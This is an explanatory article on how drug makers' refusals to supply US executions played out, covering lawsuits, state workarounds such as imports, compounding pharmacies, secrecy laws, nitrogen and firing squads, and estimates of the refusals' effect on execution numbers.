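Arkansas planned a rapid series of executions for April 2017, before one of its drugs expired. It had bought the paralytic, vecuronium bromide, from McKesson, a large wholesaler whose contract with the manufacturer barred sales for executions. According to McKesson's complaint, prison officials placed the order using their medical director's licence and had the drug delivered to a health facility. McKesson (2017) said that it asked for the drug back when it found out, got the state's promise to return it, and refunded the full price, but the state kept the drug.

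McKesson sued over ten vials. A judge barred the state from using them on April 14, and McKesson withdrew its request the next day because a federal court had halted all the executions. When an appeals court lifted that halt, the company sued again before a new judge, Alice Gray. After a five-hour hearing on April 19, Gray also ruled for McKesson, finding enough evidence to put the drug's ownership in question. The state's lawyers argued that her order amounted to a stay of execution, which a judge at her level had no power to grant. Lynch reported in *Justices clear stops on lethal drug* that the Arkansas Supreme Court lifted the order three hours before the next scheduled executions and gave no reasons. Arkansas then executed four men within eight days.

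The lawsuit continued without them. That summer Gray rejected the state's claim that it was immune from suit. One of the state's lawyers had argued that McKesson "made a mistake but cannot unwind the transaction", according to the Portland Press Herald. By April 2018 the remaining vecuronium had expired, and the state supreme court dismissed the case as moot at both sides' request. Womack's concurring opinion in *State of Arkansas v. McKesson Medical-Surgical, Inc* (2018) dealt mostly with which county should have heard the case. No court decided whether Arkansas had obtained the drug unlawfully.

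Nevada's case went better for the manufacturer. The state was due to execute Scott Dozier on July 11, 2018. He had given up his appeals and wanted to die. Alvogen, which made the midazolam, sued the day before the execution. Less than nine hours before Dozier was due to die, Judge Elizabeth Gonzalez barred the state from using the company's drug. She later heard evidence for a week and issued a ruling in September. The Death Penalty Information Center describes this as the first court hearing into a state's misconduct in acquiring execution drugs.

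Gonzalez found that Nevada had acted in bad faith. Prison officials knew that Alvogen objected and had controls in place. When the prison's pharmacy director learned of Alvogen's objections, she asked whether to order more before the press found out and the supplier cut her off. A buyer who pays in good faith can often keep goods that the seller should not have sold, but Nevada could not claim this protection because of what its officials knew.

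Two other companies, Sandoz and Hikma, had joined the case and also objected to Nevada's use of their drugs. Gonzalez said the state's conduct disturbed her but refused to protect either company. Alvogen's contract with the distributor, Cardinal Health, barred sales for lethal injection, but she had no evidence that Sandoz or Hikma had such controls with Cardinal when Nevada bought their drugs.

That ruling did not last as a precedent. Dozier killed himself in prison in early 2019. That October, the Nevada Supreme Court vacated the injunction in *State Vs. Alvogen, Inc* (2019) because no execution was pending and the midazolam would soon expire. In April 2020 the companies took back their expired drugs and refunded the price, and each side paid its own legal costs. Nevada was left with no drugs for an execution. A year later Hikma demanded that the same prison department return more of its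 products, and again the drugs expired before the demand had any effect.

The companies therefore got no binding ruling that their terms apply to a prison. But they could delay executions, and execution drugs have short shelf lives. Fifteen states backed Nevada's appeal, complaining that harassment by campaigners and threats of boycotts were keeping them from carrying out their voters' wishes. Nevada's lawyer told the court that if companies could bring such suits, "the death penalty is effectively dead", though he had every reason to exaggerate. In a brief quoted in The Nevada Independent's *Officials warn that expiring drugs means Dozier execution must take place before*, local prosecutors argued that subterfuge would have been a legitimate choice for the state, given the companies' refusal to sell.

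### The Dutch complaint against Mylan

Mylan, an American maker of generic drugs, was slower than most of its rivals to restrict sales for executions. Reprieve warned Mylan that it was the only approved manufacturer of rocuronium bromide with no controls against use in executions. In 2015 Mylan moved its headquarters to the Netherlands for tax reasons, which opened it to a complaint there. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines on how multinational companies should behave. Each participating government runs an office, called a national contact point, that hears complaints and tries to mediate but cannot fine companies or order them to do anything.

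Bart Stapert, a Dutch human rights lawyer, complained in March 2015 that Mylan had not protected its medicines from misuse in executions. In July, the Netherlands National Contact Point (NCP) decided that the complaint deserved further consideration and offered to mediate, according to its *Publication initial assessment for Stapert* (2015). In September, Mylan said it did not condone such use and promised to bar its distributors by contract from selling rocuronium for lethal injections.

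The office published its final statement in April 2016 and an evaluation in September 2017. The evaluation recommended that drug companies add drugs to their restricted lists as states change protocols, check sales data every month or two, write to officials in states that carry out executions, and take a clear position against secrecy laws. Neither document bound Mylan, but the company had already changed its contracts by then.

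It is unclear how much the complaint influenced Mylan's decision. In 2014, an investment firm sold about $70 million of Mylan shares because the company could not promise that its drugs would not be used in executions. The Dutch pension fund ABP then spent nine months in talks with Mylan and sold its remaining shares, worth about €9 million, in August 2015, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The Dutch foreign ministry had also been in contact with the company. Mylan changed its policy a month after ABP's sale and did not say which of these pressures had led to the change.

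### Conscience, money and foreign law

Drug companies usually explained their refusals in medical terms. Pfizer said it made its products to enhance and save patients' lives. Such explanations may have been sincere, since Abbott made its request in 2001, when nobody was paying attention to where prisons got their drugs. But Abbott's objection alone led to no controls.

The commercial reasons are easier to document. Foa wrote that companies feared lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of major shareholders. According to Reprieve, New York State's pension fund repeatedly raised financial and legal concerns with Pfizer. Goldberg (2016) argues in *The Highest Pharmaceutical Companies in the Land* that Pfizer did not act mainly out of moral obligation, and sees its refusal as a sign of how far distaste for lethal injection had spread.

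Most manufacturers also had very little money to lose by refusing to supply prisons, since an execution uses only a few vials of drugs that hospitals buy in bulk. Supplying them could cost a great deal more. McKesson had a harder choice because its parent company earned about $7.8 million a year from Arkansas, nearly all of it through the branch that had made the sale. It risked that business by going to court over ten vials to protect its reputation and its agreement with Pfizer.

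Reprieve's cooperative approach suited companies in this position. Foa says that she worked with or advised almost every global drug company affected, and that cooperation worked best. Her group could show a board that a rival had kept its drugs from prisons while still supplying patients, so it did not need to persuade the board that the death penalty was wrong.

Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, give European governments most of the credit. For decades, those governments had tried to end the American death penalty through treaties, protests, Supreme Court briefs and refusals to extradite suspects, with little effect. In 2010 they discovered that executions depended on goods made or traded in their own territory. Restricting those goods let them constrain American states without persuading American judges or legislators. Gibson and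 Lain call this a moral marketplace, in which foreign norms entered the United States through trade after failing to enter through law.

The order of events partly supports the argument that European governments drove the refusals. Hospira had disapproved of executions for years but left the market only after Italy asked for guarantees, and manufacturers tightened their distribution after the shortage that followed. The argument is weaker for the later refusals. Lundbeck restricted pentobarbital under pressure from campaigners and shareholders, five months before the European Union acted. Alvogen's midazolam was never on the European list, and an American pension fund pressed Pfizer, an American company. European governments probably caused the shortage and made the supply chain a public issue, while investors and campaigners extended the refusals to companies and drugs that European law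 could not reach.

### Pharmacists and gas suppliers

Pharmacists' associations acted late. In March 2015 the American Pharmacists Association adopted a policy discouraging its members from taking part in executions, which it said conflicts with their role as health care providers. The International Academy of Compounding Pharmacists, whose members mix drugs to order, took a similar position the same month. The academy's position may have mattered more, because states that could no longer buy from manufacturers were turning to compounding pharmacists. Both policies used the word "discourage", which is milder than the American Medical Association's prohibition, and neither association could take away a pharmacist's licence.

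Gas companies had no comparable professional code. Alabama carried out the first execution by nitrogen in January 2024, and by March three of the largest American suppliers, Airgas, Air Products and Matheson Gas, had barred the use of their nitrogen in executions. These were company policies like the drug makers', but nitrogen is a common industrial gas, much harder to track than a hospital sedative, and Alabama went on using it.

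Professional norms played some part in the drug makers' refusals. Companies drew on medicine's view of what drugs are for, and in 2011 the German Medical Association supported a health minister's appeal to German firms not to supply thiopental for executions, as Chemistry World reported. But Lundbeck and Pfizer were following company policy, not enforcing a professional code, and no professional body could have expelled them for selling to prisons. Their policies were hard to ignore where export controls or a sales contract backed them. A wholesaler who broke Pfizer's terms risked losing Pfizer as a supplier, a more serious consequence than the disapproval a pharmacist might face from some colleagues for disregarding the 2015 position.

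## How did states get around the drug shortage?

When sodium thiopental became scarce in 2010, prison officials first tried to get more from other states and foreign sellers. Federal agents and courts blocked the imports. States then switched drugs or paid small pharmacies to mix them, and passed laws to hide who supplied the drugs. A few have since turned to nitrogen gas or firing squads. Apart from the imports, most of these workarounds are still in use, and the secrecy laws have probably done the most to protect them.

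### Borrowed and imported thiopental

Asking another state for drugs was the cheapest option. California sent corrections officers to Arizona to collect twelve grams of thiopental, and a California official wrote afterwards, "You guys in AZ are life savers." In *Behind the Curtain*, a 2018 report for the Death Penalty Information Center, Konrad describes Arkansas as supplying Oklahoma, Mississippi and Tennessee, apparently out of goodwill, since none of them paid. Texas gave Virginia the drugs for an execution in 2015 to repay a similar favour from 2013. Such transfers can allow an execution to go ahead on schedule, but they don't increase the total supply, and the drugs keep expiring.

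States also told each other where to buy drugs. In 2010 Georgia told Arkansas about Dream Pharma, the wholesaler in the London driving school, and Arkansas told Arizona. A pharmacist advising Arizona questioned whether the firm was reputable and thought it "pretty likely" that its thiopental lacked American approval. Arizona bought the drug anyway to execute Jeff Landrigan that October. His lawyers learned only days before the execution that the drug was foreign, and Arizona refused to obey a federal judge's order to say where it came from. The Supreme Court let the execution go ahead because Landrigan lacked the information about the drug that Arizona had withheld.

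At least nine states imported thiopental illegally in 2010 and early 2011. The Drug Enforcement Administration then seized supplies from five of them: Alabama, Georgia, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Meanwhile, death-row prisoners sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, for letting the drug into the country. A judge ruled for them in 2012, and a federal appeals court largely agreed in *Cook v. FDA* (2013).

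FDA Law Blog (2013) quotes the appeals court's reasoning, which was based on the wording of the statute. The FDA has wide discretion to ignore the misuse of a drug inside the country, but at the border it must refuse any drug that appears to be unapproved. The agency had conceded that this thiopental appeared to be unapproved. States could still keep what they already had because the judge lacked the power to make the FDA demand its return, according to ABA Journal's *DC Circuit blocks import of lethal injection drug*.

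Prices rose quickly. An Indian company, Kayem, had charged Louisiana and Nebraska $2 a vial for thiopental. When South Dakota asked for some, Kayem's owner, who did not want to help with executions, quoted $20 to put the state off. South Dakota bought 500 vials anyway and never used them. By 2015 Chris Harris, the middleman who had sold Naari's samples to Nebraska, was charging about $27 a vial and insisting on orders of at least 1,000. Nebraska paid him $54,000 for thiopental and a paralytic, and Arizona paid nearly $27,000 for thiopental. Texas ordered 1,000 vials at the same time from a seller it would not name, and many people suspect the seller was also Harris.

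None of the 2015 orders reached a prison. FedEx refused to deliver Nebraska's drugs because they lacked import papers, and returned them to the sender. They never left India, and the state could not recover its money. The FDA seized Arizona's shipment at the Phoenix airport and Texas's in Houston. Arizona argued that the courts had decided *Cook* wrongly, but the FDA replied that it still had to follow the court order. Texas sued for a final decision and got one in April 2017, when the FDA refused to release the state's vials.

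### The Justice Department's 2019 opinion

Two years later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the Food and Drug Administration Has Jurisdiction over Articles* (2019) that the FDA has no authority over anything intended for use in a lawful execution. Nobody may distribute a new drug until the FDA has found it safe and effective for its intended use. The office reasoned that a drug intended to kill can never pass that test, so enforcing the rule against execution drugs would amount to banning them. Yet Congress has repeatedly authorised the death penalty, on the assumption that there are lawful ways to carry it out.

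The lawyers relied on a 2000 Supreme Court decision about tobacco. The Court held that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes, because regulating them as drugs would have meant banning them, and Congress plainly expected them to stay on sale. The 2019 opinion extends this reasoning to electric chairs, gas chambers and firing squad guns.

The Appeal's *U.S. drug companies won't help execute people* objected that eating is also legal, yet nobody concludes that the FDA should stop checking food. A better reply may be that thiopental has the narrower purpose in an execution of keeping the prisoner unconscious, and a regulator could sensibly check whether an imported batch would do that.

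Fordham law professor Deborah Denno thought the Justice Department's opinion was meant to let prisons buy drugs abroad, according to ABA Journal's *FDA lacks jurisdiction to regulate lethal injection drugs, Justice Department argues*. The opinion did not reopen the trade in thiopental, because the 2012 court order still stood. The regulatory news service RAPS reported that the FDA said it would follow the opinion only as far as that order allowed. But the order covers only thiopental, so a state could import another drug, such as pentobarbital. If a state has done so, its secrecy law may well hide it.

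### Pentobarbital and midazolam

Switching to another drug was easier than smuggling thiopental. Oklahoma replaced it with pentobarbital in late 2010, and a federal appeals court approved the switch. Pentobarbital is also a fast-acting barbiturate, so the procedure changed little. Other states followed, sometimes at very short notice. One Arizona prisoner complained that the state had announced its new protocol eighteen hours before his execution, but the courts let the execution proceed. States could get pentobarbital from its manufacturer, Lundbeck, only until the company introduced distribution controls in July 2011.

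In 2013, Florida turned to midazolam, a sedative that doctors commonly use to calm patients before an operation. Prisoners' lawyers argued that it could not keep a person unconscious through the pain of the other two drugs, and three executions in 2014 gave them evidence. In January, Dennis McGuire gasped and made choking sounds for about ten minutes in Ohio. In April, Clayton Lockett spoke after Oklahoma's team had declared him unconscious, and he died 43 minutes after the execution began. In July, Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona.

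Midazolam may not have been the only cause of the problems in Lockett's execution. Fan notes in *The Supply-Side Attack on Lethal Injection and the Rise of Execution Secrecy* that the executioners had trouble finding a vein and that Lockett did not receive the full dose. Three years later, though, witnesses reported gasping, heaving or similar signs at seven of the eleven executions that used the drug. State officials usually called such movements involuntary. Nobody in the witness room could tell whether they were, but the number of reports makes it hard to dismiss them all.

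Oklahoma's prisoners took the question to the Supreme Court, which ruled against them five to four in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015). The majority deferred to a trial judge's finding that midazolam would probably work. It also held that prisoners who challenge a method of execution must identify a less painful one that the state can use. The prisoners would have preferred thiopental or pentobarbital, but Oklahoma could get neither, largely because manufacturers had refused to supply the drugs. Doctors' refusal had hurt the prisoners in *Baze* in much the same way.

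One substitution did fail because a drug maker objected. Missouri announced that it would use propofol, the most widely used anaesthetic in American hospitals. Its German manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, warned that the European Union would respond by restricting exports, which could put millions of patients at risk. The governor called off the execution and told officials to find another drug. The maker of thiopental had no such leverage, because few hospitals still needed that drug.

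### Pharmacies that mix drugs to order

A compounding pharmacy normally serves patients who cannot take a standard product, such as someone who needs a liquid version of a pill. The FDA does not check compounded drugs for safety or effectiveness before sale. Compounding appeals to prisons because a pharmacist can make pentobarbital from its ingredients without being bound by any manufacturer's contracts. South Dakota seems to have been the first state to execute someone with a compounded drug, in October 2012, and Georgia, Missouri and Texas soon did the same.

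Missouri, for example, paid more than $30,000 to the Apothecary Shoppe in Tulsa for the drugs used in three executions. An official once drove to Oklahoma with $11,000 in an envelope and drove back with the drugs. The pharmacy had no licence to do business in Missouri. Inspectors later found 1,892 violations of Oklahoma's guidelines at the pharmacy, and found that staff extended expiry dates without proper testing.

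After reporters exposed the arrangement, Missouri switched to another pharmacy, Foundation Care. The FDA had classified Foundation Care as "high risk" after finding practices that could contaminate its products. According to Konrad, Missouri used the pharmacy's drugs in seventeen executions between 2014 and 2017.

Georgia officials were about to execute Kelly Gissendaner in March 2015 when they noticed that her pentobarbital was cloudy. They told her lawyers that they were postponing the execution, then called back five minutes later to say that they might go ahead, because the pharmacist was not sure which week's batch he had looked at. They eventually did postpone it. A video later showed clumps like cottage cheese floating in the liquid. Georgia suggested that it had stored the drug at too low a temperature, but its own expert said that the pharmacy might have made it badly.

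Compounding execution drugs has lasted longer than importing them did. Pharmacists who do this work go against their professional associations, which have discouraged it since 2015, and they tend to stop when people find out. Texas lost its supplier in 2013 after the pharmacy's name became public. States that depend on these pharmacists therefore have a strong reason to keep them anonymous.

### What secrecy laws hide

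Secrecy laws make information about executions confidential. Older ones covered the executioner's name. Many newer ones also cover the identity of anyone who made, mixed, tested, sold or transported the drugs, and a few conceal the qualifications of the people who inject them. In South Dakota, anyone who discloses this information risks a year in prison and a $2,000 fine.

Missouri led other states in execution secrecy. In 2007, after a lawsuit exposed the dyslexic surgeon who had run the state's executions, legislators made anyone who revealed the identity of an execution team member liable for damages, but set no standards for the surgeon's successors. In 2013 the prison department extended this protection to its drug supplier by redefining the team to include it.

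Konrad counted thirteen states that passed new secrecy laws between January 2011 and August 2018, and at least eight more that relied on existing laws or policies to withhold the same kind of information. Seventeen states carried out 246 lethal injections in that period, and all of them withheld some information. All but Delaware concealed where the drugs came from. Fourteen kept witnesses from seeing part of the procedure, fifteen kept them from hearing it throughout, and none ensured that witnesses knew when each drug was injected.

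Secrecy laws weaken a campaign that works by naming suppliers. Reprieve had released Dream Pharma's address and phone number, and it put out a press release every time a state used Lundbeck's pentobarbital. Once a supplier's name is public, shareholders can sell, customers can leave, a manufacturer can check its contracts and a pharmacy board can ask to see the prescription. Without the name, they don't know which company is involved. Arkansas admitted in a 2017 court filing that it needed secrecy to stop companies from joining lawsuits and introducing "even more distribution controls".

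In August 2018, Fresenius Kabi suspected that Nebraska was about to execute Carey Dean Moore with two of its drugs, partly because no other company made potassium chloride vials of the size Nebraska had. Nebraska would not name its supplier and executed Moore on schedule. South Carolina is a more direct test of whether secrecy helps states get drugs. It had executed nobody since 2011 because it could not get them. It passed a secrecy law in 2023, had pentobarbital within months, and resumed executions in 2024.

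Legislators usually say that they want to protect suppliers from harassment. Some suppliers did face it, and Fan cites a pharmacy owner who described threats, hate mail and constant calls from the press. Other claims are less well supported. Officials' main example of a serious threat, against the Apothecary Shoppe, was an email from a retired professor who gave his own name and telephone number. In *Glossip*, Oklahoma told the Supreme Court that campaigners had scared off its pharmacy, but the letter it filed as proof, with the names blacked out, was one that a Texas pharmacy had written to the Texas prison department.

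The large manufacturers did not want this protection. Fresenius Kabi and Sandoz asked a court to make Ohio reveal whose drugs it held, so they could find out who had broken their contracts.

Secrecy also makes it harder for prisoners to win in court. Missouri's lawyers argued that prisoners had not proved the state's drugs were dangerous, while using the secrecy law to withhold the pharmacy's safety record. Most courts have accepted such laws. The federal appeals court for Arizona briefly halted Wood's execution because the state would not identify its supplier, but the Supreme Court overruled it the day before he died.

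### Did campaigners cause the secrecy?

Fan (2015) attributes much of the states' secrecy and switching of drugs to the pressure on suppliers. After campaigners drove away the reliable manufacturers, states continued executions with less familiar drugs, which made suffering more likely, and hid their remaining sources to avoid losing them too. She concludes that people who want to reduce suffering should not pressure licensed compounding pharmacies. They should instead oppose last-minute changes of drug and demand enough notice to test each new protocol in court. She would let states conceal who supplies a drug, but not which drug they plan to use.

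The dates only partly support her argument. Of the seven states in her table, Missouri, Arkansas and Louisiana passed their first laws between 2007 and 2010, and Reprieve did not launch its project against lethal injection until 2010. Missouri's law began as a response to embarrassment over a doctor. But most of the laws came later, and the sponsor of Ohio's law said the state needed it because manufacturers had stopped selling the drugs. The campaign probably better explains why states extended secrecy to drug suppliers than why they first wanted it.

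Her advice about pharmacies is harder to accept. It assumes that a licence is a fair guide to quality, but both of Missouri's suppliers had very poor records, which became public only because reporters got past the secrecy. Secrecy also caused problems for Oklahoma's own officials, who executed Charles Warner with a wrong drug in January 2015 and nearly did the same to Richard Glossip that September. A grand jury found that "paranoia" about identifying participants had led administrators to break their own rules. Konrad suggests that Warner's lawyers would have noticed the mistake if they had seen the labels.

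Secrecy has since spread beyond suppliers. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (July 2026) reports false statements by government officials, executions that media witnesses could not attend, and new laws intended to evade judicial review.

### Nitrogen and the firing squad

A state can also choose a method that needs no drugs. Alabama became the first to use nitrogen when it executed Kenneth Smith in January 2024. It had tried to execute him by injection in 2022, but staff could not place the intravenous lines. The prisoner breathes the gas through a mask and dies from lack of oxygen. Louisiana used the method to execute Jessie Hoffman in March 2025. A lack of drugs had kept that state from executing anyone for 15 years, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*.

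Prisoners are still challenging nitrogen in court, so its future as an execution method is less certain than its supply. Anthony Boyd, an Alabama prisoner, argued in 2025 that it would slowly suffocate him and asked for a firing squad. The Supreme Court turned him down. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Court had denied him "the barest form of mercy", according to Davis Vanguard's *Surge in Death Penalty Cases Results in 47 Executions Across 11 States* (2026). Boone's *What to know about the evolution of execution methods in the US* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court sent another Alabama prisoner's challenge back to the trial judge, saying that the method needed more study.

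South Carolina executed Brad Sigmon by firing squad in March 2025, the first such American execution in nearly 15 years, and used the method again that November. By April 2026 five states allowed it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Idaho passed a law making the firing squad its main method from July 2026. Prisons already have guns and people who can use them, so no supplier seems able to block the method by refusing to sell.

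In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew the federal pentobarbital protocol, which the first Trump administration had used to execute 13 people. A review had found "significant uncertainty" about whether the drug causes needless suffering, according to Michigan Public's *Justice Department to allow firing squads for executions* (2026). On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department reinstated the protocol and told the Bureau of Prisons to add other methods, including the firing squad. In its report, the department acknowledged that drug companies' objections had pushed some states towards other methods and said the bureau "should follow suit".

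The Pentagon then announced in October that Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, would face a firing squad there in December. The announcement came days after a botched lethal injection in Tennessee (Treisman, 2026, *Trump approved the military's 1st firing squad execution since WWII. Why now?*). The plan still stood on November 30 (Scripps News, 2026, *A look at the history of firing squad executions in the US*). Shortages therefore only partly explain the use of these older methods. Officials also want a method that is less likely to go wrong in front of witnesses.

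### Which refusals each route defeats

States mostly looked first for the same drug elsewhere, then for a similar drug, and only much later for a method without drugs. These stages overlapped, and a state that found a pharmacist willing to supply a drug discreetly often didn't need to try anything else.

| Route | First used | Refusal it gets round | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps between states | About 2010 | One maker's halt in supply | Useful until the stock expires |
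| Foreign sellers | 2010 | Refusal by the only American maker | Courts closed it for thiopental in 2012 |
| Pentobarbital from its maker | 2010 | Refusal to supply thiopental | Lundbeck cut off sales in 2011 |
| Compounding pharmacies | 2012 | Refusal by every manufacturer | Lasts while the pharmacy stays anonymous |
| Midazolam | 2013 | Refusal to supply barbiturates | The Supreme Court allowed it, but its makers also refused |
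| Secrecy about suppliers | Mostly from 2011 | Boycotts, contract claims and professional discipline | Most courts accept it |
| Nitrogen | 2024 | Refusal by drug makers and by people who place intravenous lines | In use, with a court challenge pending |
| Firing squad | Revived in 2025 | The same refusals, and those of gas suppliers | Spreading |

Switching to a new drug works only until its maker also refuses to supply it. Secrecy protects people who participate despite their profession's or industry's refusal, so it weakens any refusal that depends on identifying them, but it can't help a state that has nobody willing to sell. Executions by nitrogen or firing squad need no drugs and very little help from doctors, but they lack the resemblance to medical care that had made lethal injection attractive to officials.

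## Did the refusals reduce executions, and at what cost?

Executions in the United States fell from 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009 and 28 in 2015, according to The Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice. About two thirds of that decline came before the drug shortage. The refusals probably prevented or delayed some executions after 2010, but estimates of how many vary widely with the method. The national effect did not last. Executions reached a low of 11 in 2021 and climbed to 47 in 2025, the most since 2009.

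The number of executions has stayed high in 2026. *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) reported 153 executions from the start of 2022 to about November 20, 2026. Of these, 114 took place from 2022 through 2025 (18, 24, 25 and 47 per year), which leaves 39 for 2026. Florida carried out 20 of those 39, a state record it reached on November 19.

### What the earlier trend predicts

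A simple way to estimate the effect is to assume that executions would otherwise have kept falling at their earlier rate. They fell from 98 to 52 in ten years, or about 6% a year. Six more years at that rate would have brought the 2015 total to 52 × (52/98)^0.6, or about 36. The actual total was 28, about eight lower.

| Year | Executions | Prediction from the 1999–2009 trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
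| 2012 | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| 2015 | 28 | 36 | −8 |
| 2016 | 20 | 33 | −13 |
| 2021 | 11 | 24 | −13 |
| 2025 | 47 | 19 | +28 |

The shortage had little visible effect on execution totals at first. In 2012, two years after thiopental ran short, the number of executions matched the prediction, presumably because states had switched to pentobarbital. Executions later fell below the prediction, and the total shortfall from 2010 to 2015 was about 17. The low in 2021 is poor evidence about the effect of drug shortages because the pandemic had disrupted courts and prisons. By 2025, the annual total was more than twice the prediction.

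These estimates depend on the starting year. Executions peaked in 1999, and starting from a peak makes the decline before the shortage look steeper, which makes the shortage's estimated effect smaller. Starting from 2000, when there were 85 executions, gives a prediction of 37 for 2015 and a gap of nine. Starting from 2001, when there were 66, gives a decline of only 3% a year, a prediction of 43 and a gap of 15.

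The estimate also depends on using 2009 as the last year before the shortage. Executions had stopped across the country for several months in 2007 and 2008 while the Supreme Court considered *Baze*, and the totals for those years were only 42 and 37. Some of the delayed executions probably took place in 2009, which would make that year's total unusually high. Replacing the 2009 figure with the average for 2007 to 2009, about 44, steepens the decline from 1999 to about 8% a year and lowers the prediction for 2015 to 27, one fewer than the actual total of 28. The estimated reduction can therefore be large or zero, depending on which of several equally defensible choices are made.

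### States with and without drugs

Differences between states are more informative. When The Marshall Project surveyed the 31 death penalty states in April 2016, only four were carrying out lethal injections. Texas, Missouri and Georgia used pentobarbital alone, and Alabama used three drugs whose source it would not reveal. Louisiana had halted executions because it could not find drugs. Virginia, Arizona and Arkansas had drugs that were about to expire.

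Texas, Missouri and Georgia carried out 28 executions between them in 2009 and 24 in 2015. In the rest of the country, the total fell from 24 to four. If it had fallen only as fast as in those three states, the other states would have carried out about 21 executions in 2015, 17 more than they did. Texas by itself may be a fairer comparison, because its executions fell from 24 to 13 even though it had drugs. At Texas's rate of decline, the other states would have carried out 13, nine more than they did.

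Both figures are probably too high. The three states were singled out because they were still executing people in 2016, which builds part of the result into the comparison. States with drugs also tended to be the ones that had tried hardest to get them. A state that executed nobody may still have had drugs. In the survey, 17 states had executed nobody since 2010, but one of them, Kansas, had not executed anyone since 1965.

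Ohio is a clearer case. It planned 11 executions for 2016 but carried out none because it could not find drugs, and it moved several to dates as late as 2019. Ohio executed a few people in 2017 and 2018, but in 2019 a federal judge compared its lethal injections to waterboarding, and Governor Mike DeWine stopped executions. The drug shortage had delayed executions long enough for a different obstacle to end them.

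### Other reasons for the decline

When the Supreme Court heard *Glossip* in 2015, Justice Samuel Alito accused death penalty opponents of waging a "guerrilla war" against the supply of drugs. Deborah Denno told The Marshall Project that he greatly exaggerated the activists' power and overlooked growing public scepticism.

The fall in death sentences supports her. Courts imposed well over 100 a year for part of the 2000s but fewer than 25 in 2025, according to Lotz's *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). The Death Penalty Information Center's *The Death Penalty in 2025* (2025) reports that most juries that could have imposed a death sentence that year chose not to. Fewer sentences eventually mean fewer executions, but the delay can be very long. Two prisoners whom states tried to execute in the autumn of 2026 had committed their crimes in 1995 and 1996. A fall in sentences around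 2000 would therefore have begun to reduce executions about when drugs became scarce, so we cannot separate the two effects using yearly execution totals.

Court rulings also stopped executions for reasons unrelated to drugs. Florida's executions were on hold in 2016 because the Supreme Court had struck down the state's sentencing rules in *Hurst v. Florida*. Other litigation is harder to classify because prisoners could challenge the new protocol each time a state changed drugs. Some of the delay in court was therefore an indirect result of the refusals.

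Governors and presidents can stop executions on their own authority. President Joe Biden commuted the sentences of 37 of the 40 people on federal death row. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced that he would commute more than 500 death sentences, though the state supreme court must approve 382 of them. The two anaesthesiologists' withdrawal from the Morales case may have helped start California's long pause in executions, but it cannot explain Newsom's decision 20 years later.

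### Florida's surge

Florida's increase from one execution in 2024 to 19 in 2025 accounted for 18 of the country's 22 additional executions that year. Executions in the rest of the country rose from 24 in 2024 to 28 in 2025, and there have been 19 so far in 2026. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida’s Outlier Status* (2026) pointed out in August that executions elsewhere were declining.

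In Florida the governor signs the death warrants, and Ron DeSantis has signed them at a pace the state had not seen in decades. In July 2026 he predicted that his administration would probably carry out more executions than any other in Florida's history. Robin Maher, who runs the Death Penalty Information Center, told Lotz that the national rise in executions in 2025 reflected the Trump administration's enthusiasm for them and some state officials' willingness to go along with it. On his first day back in office, Trump had ordered his attorney general to make sure states had enough drugs for lethal injections.

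Florida's surge suggests that drug makers' objections have little effect on a governor who is determined to execute people and has a source of drugs. Florida keeps its source secret, so outsiders cannot tell how secure it is. South Carolina was also determined, but it went 13 years without an execution, largely because it lacked drugs. The refusals seem to have mattered most in states that wanted to execute people but had not yet found a supplier or another method.

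### Did the refusals make executions crueller?

Fan warned that driving away reliable manufacturers would push states towards riskier drugs. Reprieve's *Lethal injection in the modern era* (2024) found that executions went wrong whichever main drug a state used. The report combined four lists of troubled executions and counted an execution as botched if, for example, the prisoner showed signs of consciousness or pain after receiving the drugs, or staff had trouble placing the intravenous line. It found 73 botched executions among the 1,407 lethal injections that states and the federal government carried out or attempted up to December 2023, or about 5%. The true number is probably higher, because prisons often conceal part of the procedure.

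Reprieve's finding does not refute Fan, since executions can go wrong under every drug but more often under some than others. Reprieve also led the campaign against suppliers and had an obvious interest in showing that the older drugs were no better. But some of its cases show that executions also went wrong before the shortage. In Florida in 2006, staff pushed the needle through Angel Diaz's veins and injected the drugs into the surrounding tissue, and the execution took more than half an hour. In September 2009, Ohio staff tried 18 places over more than two hours to find a usable vein in Romell Broom before they gave up.

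A better supply of thiopental would not have helped Diaz or Broom. About three fifths of the botched executions in Reprieve's study involved trouble with the intravenous line, and placing that line depends on the prisoner's veins and the skill of the person inserting it. If refusals made that problem worse, refusals by doctors and nurses probably contributed more than refusals by drug makers.

Other cases in the study support Fan. Most of Arkansas's botched executions took place during its rush of executions in April 2017. The federal government botched three of the 13 executions it carried out in 2020 and 2021, all with compounded pentobarbital. That is 23%, far above the overall rate, though three cases are too few to prove much about the drug.

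Delaying an execution may make it more likely to be botched. Reprieve's statisticians found that the odds of a botched execution rose by about 6% with each year of the prisoner's age. If that rate holds over a longer period, a ten-year delay would raise the odds by nearly 80%, taking a risk of 5% to about 9%. Most prisoners would presumably accept that in exchange for ten more years of life. Executions of Black prisoners were botched 8% of the time, compared with 4% for white prisoners, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

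An execution that looks peaceful may not be painless. Lain cites a 2020 national study in which 84% of autopsies after lethal injections showed acute pulmonary oedema, fluid in the lungs that can feel like drowning. An autopsy cannot show whether the prisoner was awake to feel it, and ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026) reports that experts still disagree. Some told a federal review that pentobarbital could cause a feeling of suffocation, while specialists quoted in a later report by the second Trump administration said that a lethal dose makes the prisoner unconscious first.

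### The failed execution of Christa Pike

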